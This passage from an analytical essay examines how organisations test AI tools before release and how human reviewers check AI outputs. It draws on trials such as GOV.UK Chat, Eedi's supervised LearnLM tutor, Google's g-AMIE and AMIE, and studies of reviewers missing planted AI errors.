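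The gatekeeper also has to compare the tool with current practice. During a silent trial, staff work as usual, so each case can produce one answer from the tool and one from a person, and a judge who doesn't know which is which can mark both. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, recommends also comparing the tool with a simple clinical baseline. A tool that is right 90% of the time adds little if a one-page checklist is right 89% of the time.

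Then she needs a threshold. In the worked model's terms, with $q$ for the tool's accuracy, $p$ for the users' own and $K$ for the cost of wrong advice relative to missing advice, release does more good than harm if

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > K \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For users who are right 60% of the time on their own, the tool has to be right more than 60% of the time if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If wrong advice is four times as harmful as the other kind, the threshold rises to about 86%, and if it is ten times as harmful, to about 94%.

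A silent trial cannot show what people will do with the advice, because nobody sees it. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends following the silent phase with a small pilot, and then a study with a comparison group to measure the effect on patients. These later stages can give a different answer. In a randomised trial of a generative AI tool in primary care, clinicians made better decisions with the tool, but patients' short-term outcomes did not change significantly, according to NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

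Tools still need testing after release. An update can remove old errors and add new ones, so good results for one version are weak evidence about the next. Retesting on the same cases overstates the tool's performance if the developer used those cases to fix it. Both reviews recommend that organisations decide in advance what drop in performance would make them suspend or withdraw a tool. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

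Duke University's health system monitors a tool that has drafted discharge notes about patients' social needs since November 2025. The system's innovation institute, DIHI (2026), reports that clinicians' quality scores for the notes averaged above 4.75 out of 5 over the first six months. This average suggests that the typical note is good, but a few seriously wrong notes would barely lower it.

### A release and a rejection

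In 2026, the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) released GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using official guidance, in the government's app. Users get answers instantly, so no one has time to check each one first, and GDS had to do most of the gatekeeping when it decided whether to release the chatbot.

The GOV.UK Chat team first defined six criteria for a good answer, according to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). One was groundedness, meaning that the answer sticks to the guidance the system retrieved. For a web pilot, the team scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, analysed 576 surveys and watched 99 people attempt five timed tasks each. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 641 people were later given a test version of the app and asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. Assessed accuracy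 rose from an early 76% to 90%, according to Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*.

The release came in stages. The chatbot was in the app from 26 March, without publicity, so that the team could watch how people used it (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026). The official launch followed in May, when the app had 563,000 registered users (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). The same month, the tax advice group LITRG asked the chatbot common tax questions and got mixed results (LITRG, *New GOV.UK chatbot*).

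Whether 90% accuracy was good enough depends on how well people would have done without the tool. Timed tasks can measure this if a comparable group attempts the same tasks with the ordinary website.

Amsterdam went through similar steps and decided against release. The city built Smart Check, an algorithm that used 15 pieces of data to pick out welfare applications for further investigation. An employee checked each flagged application, and the city planned to decide after a pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The city revised the algorithm after early tests showed bias. Some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to a summary by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and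 Geiger, 2025) reported the story after the pilot ended.

The city had looked for bias and tried to remove it before the pilot, so a gatekeeper who stopped at that stage could have released an unfair tool while believing it was fair. But the pilot processed real applications instead of running as a silent trial, so some of the people the tool flagged were harmed in the process of discovering the problem.

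### How little a small test tells

Suppose a gatekeeper wants to release only tools that are right at least 86% of the time, the threshold when an error does four times as much harm as missing advice. She tests each tool on 20 cases and releases it if it gets at least 17 right. She has about a 13% chance of rejecting a tool that is right 90% of the time, and about a 41% chance of releasing one that is right only 80% of the time. The table shows how these chances change in longer tests with the same 85% pass mark.

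| Test | A 90% tool fails | An 80% tool passes |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 13% | 41% |
| 85 of 100 | 4% | 13% |
| 170 of 200 | 1% | 4% |

These figures assume that the cases are independent and typical of what users will ask. If half of the available tools are right 90% of the time and the other half 80%, a tool that passes the 20-case test has only a 68% chance of being one of the better ones, up from 50% before the test. A tool that passes the 200-case test has a 96% chance.

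A good score on 20 cases also leaves a tool's true accuracy uncertain. If it gets 18 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The Government Digital Service scored 1,084 answers by hand in its web pilot. If 90% of that many independent answers were right, the margin of error would be less than 2 percentage points either way. But the pilot's answers came from 419 conversations, and a chatbot that misunderstands a user once may keep doing so. If the answers within each conversation were either all right or all wrong, the margin would be about 3 points.

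Detecting rare, serious errors takes far larger tests. If 3% of a tool's answers contain a serious error, a gatekeeper who checks 100 cases still has about a 5% chance of finding none, so a clean result cannot rule out a rate of about 3%. At that rate, a service that answers 10,000 questions a month would make 300 serious errors a month. In general, if a test of $n$ cases finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, the gatekeeper would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

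Few organisations can mark 3,000 cases by hand, but they can find more faults for the same work by focusing on the kinds of question where a serious error is most likely. The error rate from these tests doesn't directly measure how often the tool errs in ordinary use, so the gatekeeper also needs to test a random sample.

### How experts weigh what they see

A large test is of little use if the gatekeeper misreads the results. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people become reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it err, a reaction known as algorithm aversion. A gatekeeper is likely to see errors during testing, since a tool that is right 90% of the time has an 88% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 cases. Setting the pass mark before the test gives her some protection against this reaction, because she has already accepted a certain number of errors.

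Experts can also discount a tool when they know its error rates and have not seen it make mistakes. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, surveyed 372 Danish primary care doctors from about a fifth of the country's clinics. Each doctor read six descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection and estimated the probability of infection. The doctor then saw a positive or negative result and gave a new estimate. Some doctors, chosen at random, saw results from an AI tool that predicted the outcome of a laboratory test. The others saw results from a urine dipstick, a test they use routinely.

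The researchers gave both sources the same accuracy and told the doctors what it was. Each source would catch 80% of infections and correctly clear 60% of patients without one. By Bayes' rule, a positive result should double the odds of infection, and a negative one should cut them to a third. A doctor who starts with a 50% estimate of infection should therefore move to 67% after a positive result or 25% after a negative one, whichever source she has.

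The doctors changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points with the dipstick and by 7.6 points, or 41%, less with the AI. Much of the gap came from doctors who almost completely ignored the AI. Of those who saw the AI, 34.1% changed their estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 6.7% of those who saw the dipstick.

Even the doctors who used the AI misread it by giving its positive and negative results about equal weight. With these accuracy figures, a negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one, and the doctors treated the dipstick that way. A doctor who started at 50% and weighed a negative AI result at the average rate for the whole AI group would drop to about 35% instead of 25%. This affected treatment, since doctors who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds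 after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

Doctors probably weren't discounting the AI's result, even in part, to allow for information they already had. That would have been reasonable, because the AI drew on each patient's medical history, some of which the doctors had already read. But in another part of the study, Huang and colleagues showed doctors an AI result and a dipstick result together and told some of them that the AI had already used the dipstick result. These doctors should have moved their estimates about 7 points less than those who saw two independent results, but they moved them just as much.

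The study used invented patients and a hypothetical tool, and it has not been peer reviewed. The doctors also judged single cases rather than deciding whether to release the tool. Still, much like a gatekeeper reading a test report, they had a stated accuracy and no experience of the tool. A doctor who gives an AI result almost no weight has little reason to release the tool to others. The failure to notice overlap also matters for release decisions, because a gatekeeper may count a developer's study and a local test as separate evidence when they share many cases. The question of why experts hold back in this way applies to gatekeepers generally, including those who review single outputs.

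### When nobody tests for the users

If gatekeepers misjudge tools, users might do better by trying the tools themselves. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, set up an artificial market to see how well people do this. They gave 330 online participants 30 yes-or-no decisions on whether a skin mark was cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. In each round, participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, and they were paid for right answers. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

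Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, but a third of the bad systems had a high score, much as a real product can do well on a benchmark but fail in use. A final group saw enough information to identify a good system with certainty. The number of bad systems differed between groups, and participants were not told the number.

| Bad systems in the pool | Accuracy of a system picked at random | Accuracy of a system picked from those with a high score | Decisions people handed over |
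|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 of 10 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

The accuracy columns follow from the design, and the last column combines people who saw only names with those who saw scores. People handed over fewer decisions when more systems were bad, but they cut back far too little. When nine out of ten systems were bad, they still handed over a third of their decisions, although they would have done better alone, with or without the scores. Their beliefs about how many systems were bad hardly improved, even though they learned the right answer after every round.

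Showing people an imperfect accuracy score did not change how often they used AI, but it helped them choose better systems as long as not too many of the systems were bad. With three bad systems in the pool, people who saw scores got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten than people who saw only names. With six bad systems, the gain was about 0.8, and with nine it was too small to distinguish from chance.

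Full information helped most, adding about three right answers in every ten when there were nine bad systems. Participants could see which system was right 90% of the time, but they still handed over only 57.7% of their decisions. As a result, each participant got about five fewer answers right over the 30 rounds. A trustworthy release decision would solve the problem of picking a tool, but many people might still not use the tool.

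The market was harsher than most real ones in some ways. Erlei and colleagues replaced the pool after every round, so nobody could get to know a particular system, as someone who uses the same chatbot for months can. A system that is right only 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions is also far worse than a coin flip. But participants had it easier in another way, because they always found out whether an answer was right. Someone who asks a chatbot about her tax return may not find out for a year, if ever.

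### One test for everyone, or a trial each

If 1,000 users each try the 80% tool on 20 cases and adopt it when it gets at least 17 right, about 410 of them will adopt a tool they should have rejected. If one gatekeeper runs the same test for all of them, the average harm is the same, but there is a 41% chance that all 1,000 users get the tool and a 59% chance that none do.

A gatekeeper can run a better test than individual users can. The users would work through 20,000 cases in total without pooling what they learned. She can run the 200-case test with a hundredth of that effort and reduce the chance of a mistaken release to about 4%. She can also grade the answers, which most users cannot do in the fields where gatekeepers are most useful.

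The case for individual trials is stronger when users differ. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time for four fifths of users and 70% of the time for the rest, perhaps because their circumstances are unusual. Its average is 90%, so it will probably pass the gatekeeper's test despite being unsuitable for one user in five. If those users could recognise a right answer, about 89% of them would reject the tool after trying it on 20 of their own cases. A gatekeeper can find the same problem by reporting results for each group separately, but a random sample of 200 would contain only about 40 cases from the smaller group. She would need to draw extra cases from that group, and she would have to suspect in advance which group to check.

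Testing also takes time, during which users go without a tool that may be good, so delay is not automatically the cautious choice. *From AI hype to measurable clinical impact* reports that Matea Deliu, who oversees clinical information systems at a London health provider, says she would never deploy anything if she waited for every start-up to produce rigorous academic evidence. In the worked model, if all mistakes are equally serious, users make about 20 fewer right decisions in every 100 when a 90% accurate tool is withheld, and about 14 fewer when a 40% accurate tool is released.

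Her objection applies most strongly to long trials of patient outcomes. A silent trial is less demanding, since it runs alongside ordinary work and exposes no patient to the tool. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write guidance for such trials, wants them to become mandatory for medical AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS team's silent trial of software that looks for signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays. Radiologists saw none of the software's output during the trial, and the team used the results to choose its settings and prepare its safety documents. If a tool passes, a gatekeeper can start with a small group of users and widen access as marked cases accumulate, so that fewer people receive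 bad advice if the test was misleading.

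## Reviewing each output before it is sent

A tool that passes its test will still give some bad answers, and reviewing each output may catch them. Schools and clinics have tried several forms of review. The trials measure how well the AI and the reviewer do together, but they show much less about what the reviewer adds, because none of the main trials gave some users reviewed output and others the same output unreviewed.

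### An AI tutor that needs a teacher's approval

Eedi is a maths platform that many UK secondary schools use in lessons. Pupils work through short units of multiple-choice questions. Each wrong option matches a common misunderstanding, so a pupil's choice gives a good idea of where she went wrong. In May and June 2025, Google and Eedi tested LearnLM, a Google language model further trained for teaching, on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports the results.

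Pupils got help whenever they answered the first question of a unit incorrectly. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a prewritten hint and 74 to chat with a tutor. For each chat session, the platform randomly chose whether a human tutor worked alone or supervised LearnLM. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs.

LearnLM's prompt included the question, the pupil's wrong answer, an explanation of the likely misunderstanding, and instructions to keep messages short, ask guiding questions and never give away the answer. The tutor saw each draft before the pupil did, and could approve it, edit it or write something else. Her instructions were to revise each message until she would be satisfied sending it herself.

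The pupil then received a message in a chat window that looked the same in both kinds of session. Pupils had learned from the consent process that tutors might use AI, but they weren't told when. Any difference between the two kinds of session should therefore come from the messages and their timing, not from pupils' feelings about AI.

The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with no edits or a change of one or two characters. They edited or rewrote 926 drafts in all, and the typical change was a few words long. Pace was the main reason for 44.3% of these changes, usually because a pupil had found the right answer and wanted to move on. Another 33.6% made a message clearer or fixed its facts or context, and 19.5% adjusted its tone. In one case, a pupil had chosen the correct option and LearnLM drafted a message asking her to explain why it was right. The tutor sent a one-line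 explanation instead.

In the worked model, every output is either right or wrong, so edits like this don't fit it neatly. LearnLM's question was good mathematics teaching, but the tutor judged it wrong for that pupil at that moment. Tutors also had information that LearnLM lacked. One said in an interview that she liked to greet a pupil she had helped twice before, whereas LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions.

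It is unclear whether the changes of pace helped. All five tutors the researchers interviewed had seen pupils lose patience with LearnLM's questions, and pupils who give up stop learning. But pupils may learn more when they have to explain their answers, so a tutor who cuts those questions may remove the most useful part of the session.

The researchers found no harmful drafts and only five with factual errors, or 0.1% of the total. In one, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. However, the tutors who looked for errors after the trial checked only the drafts that had been edited or rewritten, so the five would not include any draft that a tutor approved without noticing a mistake. The true error rate could therefore be higher than 0.1%.

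The table shows how pupils did after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier performance.

| Help the pupil received | Right on the second try | Right on any later question in the unit | Right on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

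Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat the hints at correcting the immediate mistake, and they differed little from each other. The last column is the best measure of learning, because pupils faced a new topic without help. There, supervised LearnLM was 5.5 percentage points ahead of human tutors, but the 95% credible interval runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. The researchers put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%. The true gap may be larger, since some tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM and may have used them when working alone.

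No pupil in the trial used LearnLM without a tutor checking its messages. The trial therefore shows that supervised AI worked at least as well as human tutoring, but it did not measure what the supervision added.

The high approval rate doesn't fill that gap. A typical session had about eight turns, which means four to eight drafts, depending on whether the pupil's messages count as turns. If each draft had a 76.4% chance of passing and the edits fell at random, only 12% to 34% of sessions would have had no substantial edit. Edits probably cluster in difficult sessions, so the real share is likely to be higher, but tutors still steered many pupils' conversations at some point.

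Tutor CoPilot, an AI tool for online tutors in the United States, leaves more of the work to the tutor. She writes to the pupil and can ask the AI for suggested replies, which she may use, change or ignore. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in which pupils were more likely to master a topic if their tutor had the tool. The trial compared tutors with and without the tool, so it had no direct-access arm either.

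When a tutor is busy or tired, the easiest thing to do with LearnLM is to approve the draft in front of her, while with Tutor CoPilot it is to write her own message without using the AI. I expect LearnLM's design to let through more bad drafts and Tutor CoPilot's to leave more good ones unused.

### A doctor who signs off the AI's message

In medicine, a reviewer can wait until the conversation is over. Google's g-AMIE, a version of the medical conversation research system AMIE, interviews patients by text chat but may not give them individual advice, which includes diagnoses and any recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a test or a drug. A separate AI component checks each message for such advice before it is sent and rewrites it if necessary.

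After the interview, g-AMIE writes a medical note and drafts a message to the patient with a likely diagnosis and next steps. A doctor sees both next to the full transcript, on a screen that Google designed with ten physicians. She can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation, in which case the patient doesn't get the AI's advice. Some doctors also wanted to be able to phone the patient, order tests or arrange emergency care.

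*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* tested this arrangement on 60 invented cases, with actors as patients. Each actor played the same case with g-AMIE, with an early-career primary care doctor, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Both professions diagnose and treat patients, often with some oversight from a doctor. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers could not give advice, and they wrote the same kind of note and message. More experienced doctors then reviewed everything without knowing who had done the interview, and another group of doctors rated the results.

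| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct, as scored by an AI rater | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Patient messages the reviewing doctor accepted, sometimes after edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
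| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

These figures make g-AMIE look better than it should against doctors, who are used to seeing patients in person and giving advice during the consultation, and who had no training in this unusual way of working. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, warn that the study probably underestimates clinicians by a wide margin and doesn't show that g-AMIE is better than they are.

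The study also had no direct-access arm. The patient messages came from different kinds of interviewers, but a doctor checked all of them, so the comparison can help decide who should write the draft but not whether someone should check it.

The study contains something close to the missing comparison, because the raters judged the notes before and after the reviewing doctor's edits. When g-AMIE had written the note, the edits improved the list of possible diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Edits to notes written by humans usually did more good than harm, improving the list in 12 cases for the early-career doctors and in 10 for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

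In the worked model, editing raises accuracy only if reviewers fix more answers than they spoil, and g-AMIE's reviewers did not do this on diagnosis. Their edits tended to make the recommended tests worse and the follow-up plans better. They were also good at removing details that g-AMIE had made up, according to the researchers' reading of the edits. Overall, the raters found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of diagnoses or treatment plans.

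Some of the decline may be chance, because a good draft has more room to get worse than to get better. The reviewing doctors also had several readers in mind, including other clinicians and billing staff, and the raters may have had different priorities. Doctors also disagree about what good care looks like. In 43.3% of the g-AMIE cases, the raters thought the reviewer had not edited the patient's message appropriately, but a second panel might have agreed with the reviewer.

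This counts against the assumption that an experienced doctor's edits will improve a good AI draft. But I don't think it shows that the review was useless. The actors had no illness, so nobody could observe the harm that a dangerous message might have caused, and one such message could matter more than several small losses in the quality of a diagnosis list.

### When the patient sees the AI's answer first

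Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried the opposite arrangement with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. One hundred people with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms and then listed possible causes for them to discuss with their doctor.

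A doctor watched each chat live through a shared screen, but AMIE's messages reached the patient without her approval, which made her a switch rather than a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. She had to stop the chat if anyone was in danger, if AMIE badly upset the patient, if she saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards she talked to the patient and corrected any errors, which could undo some of the harm from a bad message.

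The supervisors never stopped a chat, but they spoke up three times: to rule out an emergency, to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

None of the 100 chats was stopped, which is reassuring, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also at lower risk than many who might use such a tool, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them less likely to push AMIE towards a bad answer.

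The study gives some idea of how accurate unfiltered advice is. Researchers checked the medical records of the 98 patients who attended their appointments eight weeks afterward. The final diagnosis, or something very close to it, was on AMIE's list in 88 cases, in the top three in 73, and first in only 55. The list was therefore usually a good starting point for an appointment, but a patient who took the first item as the answer would have been wrong 44% of the time.

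Even these figures are uncertain, because the patients' doctors had access to AMIE's list before the appointment. AMIE may therefore have influenced the diagnoses that the researchers later used to score it. No test confirmed the diagnosis in 52 cases. In the other 46, accuracy was somewhat lower but still high.

Everyone in this study had direct access to AMIE, with a supervisor on hand, and nobody received reviewed advice. Comparing the results with those of the g-AMIE study would not show the value of a doctor's review. AMIE put the right diagnosis first 56% of the time in Boston, against 81.7% for g-AMIE, but g-AMIE was tested on actors playing cases with known answers. The two studies also used different underlying models and scoring methods.

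### Insurance advice by both routes

Health insurance is unusual because buyers have received similar algorithmic advice both directly and through a human expert. The two main studies concern Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, in which many enrollees choose among competing private plans.

Gruber, Handel and colleagues (2020), in *Managing Intelligence*, studied an insurance exchange where customers spoke to an agent. The exchange gave its agents a tool that recommended plans, and the agents decided what to do with its recommendations. Customers ended up with better plans after the exchange introduced the tool. The exchange assigned customers to agents more or less at random, so the researchers could also compare agents without worrying that some had easier customers.

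Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, ran a randomised trial of software that gave advice directly to people choosing a Medicare drug plan. Some participants saw personalised information about the plans, others saw that information plus an algorithm's recommendation, and a control group had no access to the software. People who used the software were more likely to switch plans and saved more money, especially if they saw the recommendation.

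Both studies suggest that the algorithm helped compared with having no algorithm on the same route, but they don't show which route is better. The agents' customers were choosing among different products than the people in the trial, and they already had an expert to talk to before the tool arrived. A larger gain on one route could simply mean that its users had been making worse choices before. Only the second study had an arm with direct access to the algorithm, and it had no arm in which an agent passed on the advice.

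Besides filtering recommendations, an insurance agent asks questions, explains terms and may have her own reasons to prefer a plan. If customers did better with agents than alone, it would be hard to know whether the agents had blocked bad recommendations or just persuaded people to act on good ones.

Bundorf and colleagues offered software directly to people and found that those who would have responded most to it were the least likely to take part in the trial. One advantage of using an agent is that the agent can bring a tool's advice to people who would never open the software themselves. This advantage doesn't depend on catching errors, so an organisation could get it from an agent who passed on every recommendation unchanged.

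### What review costs in time and staff

The Eedi trial could not measure how much time LearnLM saved, because tutors switched between supervising it and tutoring alone within the same lesson. The researchers ran a small simulation afterwards, in which six tutors handled chats with six colleagues who played pupils. New sessions started every minute until the tutor pressed a help button or left someone waiting for more than a minute.

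| Measure | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a session | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Sessions handled at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Sessions per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Cost per session | £0.997 | £0.861 |

Supervised sessions took longer, but tutors could handle more of them at once, and the cost per session fell by 13.6%. The saving is modest because a person still reads every message. The tutor's time made up more than 99% of the cost, and without review a session would cost only the £0.004 or so spent on LearnLM. Review is worth 86p a session if it adds a lot, but a school can't tell from the trial whether it does.

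The simulation also measured the point at which tutors could no longer cope, which is a poor guide to how many sessions they should handle. At 41 sessions an hour with four to eight drafts each, a tutor has to judge a draft every 11 to 22 seconds while keeping track of several conversations. Nobody measured how well the tutors reviewed at that speed, though a test with planted errors could do so.

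The estimate also leaves out idle time. Tutors in the trial stayed on call throughout lessons, and a school or platform would have to pay them whether or not pupils needed help. Because the estimate assumes a steady stream of pupils, the real cost per session would be higher at quiet times for both kinds of tutoring.

For g-AMIE, the review took about 60% of the time that doctors had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. The comparison is rough because it involves different doctors in different studies. If it holds, a doctor could serve about 1.7 times as many patients, or about 1.5 times as many if the 6.7% of patients whose messages the doctor didn't accept then needed a full consultation.

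Doctors took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's notes than notes written by humans. Stutz and Harris attribute this to g-AMIE's wordiness, since many of the reviewers' edits cut text. Doctors also described the work as mentally demanding. Shorter notes might save doctors more time than slightly more accurate ones.

Reviewing after the conversation lets the doctor review cases when it suits her, but the patient has to wait. The study timed the review but not the queue before it, which could easily be longer in a busy clinic. Live review avoids the queue but requires a reviewer to be available during the conversation. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* describes one such service, a medical chatbot named Mo, in which a doctor must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation.

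Delay may also have affected the Eedi results. Pupils who cancelled a session before the first message arrived received a hint and counted as part of the hint group. The researchers argue that this barely affects the comparison between tutors and LearnLM, because pupils didn't know which kind of session they had. But if one kind had a longer wait, impatient pupils would have dropped out of it more often. Any such effect was probably small, since the final numbers were similar, with 504 sessions with tutors alone and 467 with LearnLM.

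The Boston study had the most labor-intensive check. A fully qualified doctor watched every chat from start to finish, so the supervision saved no staff time. The doctor watched through a shared screen, which limited the study to patients with a laptop or desktop computer, and many of them needed help to set it up. Of the 114 people who started, 12 dropped out because of system failures, technical problems on their side or departures from the study's rules. This kind of check makes medical advice harder to get for people who are less comfortable with computers, who may be among those who most need easier access to it.

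A later check by the patient's own doctor would cost less, but in 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors returned, they reported that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. An organisation that relies on such a check should at least record how often doctors do it.

### Measuring what the reviewer adds

These trials lack a direct-access arm for understandable reasons. The Eedi researchers were testing a new tool on children and wanted a qualified teacher to be responsible for every message. In medicine, the law generally reserves individual diagnosis and treatment for licensed professionals. As a result, the benefit of a gatekeeper is hardest to measure in the fields with the strongest case for having one.

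An unsupervised LearnLM might not do as well as the supervised one. The Eedi paper cites earlier studies in which AI tutors without teaching safeguards harmed learning. But LearnLM was already instructed not to give pupils the answer, and that safeguard may have prevented much of the harm whether or not a tutor was watching.

A three-arm trial comparing human tutors alone, AI with review and AI without review would settle the question. If supervision improved pupils' results on the next topic by 3 percentage points, the trial would need about 4,000 sessions in each AI arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The Eedi trial had 328 supervised sessions in its analysis of next-topic results.

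Researchers could learn something with less effort by rating drafts before and after review, as the g-AMIE study did. This works well for a single message but less well for a conversation, because a pupil's next reply depends on the message the tutor sent, and nobody knows how the pupil would have replied to the original draft. Researchers could also send a random sample of low-risk drafts without review and compare the results. Google and Eedi found no harmful content in the drafts their tutors had changed, so a school might reasonably accept this for maths hints, but a clinic would find it much harder to justify for diagnoses.

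Whether a reviewer is worth her cost also depends on the model. LearnLM and g-AMIE both ran on versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced with stronger models. A reviewer has to be better to improve on a stronger model's output, so one who was worth her cost in 2025 may not be with a newer model.

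## Which outputs reviewers let through and which they hold back

Reviewers raise accuracy only if they are much more likely to stop a wrong output than a right one. Researchers can measure this when they know which outputs are wrong, either because they planted the errors or because the correct answers became known later. Most studies that do this concern people who used an AI tool for their own decisions, so the results apply only partly to gatekeepers.

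### Wrong outputs that get through

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when a tool they have reason to trust stops working. Forty-eight participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with the help of an AI's recommendation. The researchers call them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

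The researchers told participants that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, then made its recommendations correct in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Participants classified 81.5% of the first ten recordings correctly and 58.3% of the last ten. Harder recordings don't explain the drop, because half of the participants gave an answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, and these first answers did not get significantly worse.

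Every recommendation in the last ten cases was wrong, so participants were right only when they rejected it. They rejected 58.3% of these recommendations and accepted 41.7%, not much better than chance. Participants who had already committed to an answer did no better.

Few participants noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Six of the 48 mentioned this afterwards, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants who answered first also became less confident in their unassisted answers, although these were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. A gatekeeper who has read an impressive test report could easily make the same mistake.

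The experiment was artificial in some ways. The AI got worse quickly and always in the same order. In the last ten cases, the sound also did not match the picture. The researchers meant this as an extra warning sign, but it may have confused people. Real faults may be subtler, and real reviewers are often tired or rushed, so they might notice even less.

Doctors who check AI-drafted replies to patients are much closer to true gatekeepers. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation of this work by Biro and colleagues (2025). Twenty primary care doctors received 18 patient messages, each with a draft reply that they could edit before sending. Four drafts contained errors, and the doctors failed to fix two thirds of them on average. Only one doctor addressed all four. At least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft, so the four were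 about equally hard to catch.

Before the review, 22% of the drafts were faulty. If the doctors added no faults to the other drafts, about 15% of the messages were still faulty after it. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use. No real patients were waiting for these replies, so the doctors may have been less careful than they would be at work.

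Reviewers seem to catch far more errors when they can compare the output with an original. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that a transcript can be judged by whether it matches what someone said, while a doctor reading a fluent reply to a patient has no original to compare it with. The same paper warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

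### Errors that people accept more readily from an AI

The label on an output can also affect how closely people check it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's work with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggested grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four of the five answers right, for which the fair grade was 8, and the others saw work with only one right, for which it was 2. The researchers also randomly attributed the suggestion to either a colleague or an AI.

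Each teacher then gave her own grade. The table shows how far, on average, these grades were from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Suggested grade | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points off | 1.6 points off |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points off | 1.8 points off |

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought the suggestion came from an AI. The gap was 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The researchers found no significant difference when the suggestion was too lenient.

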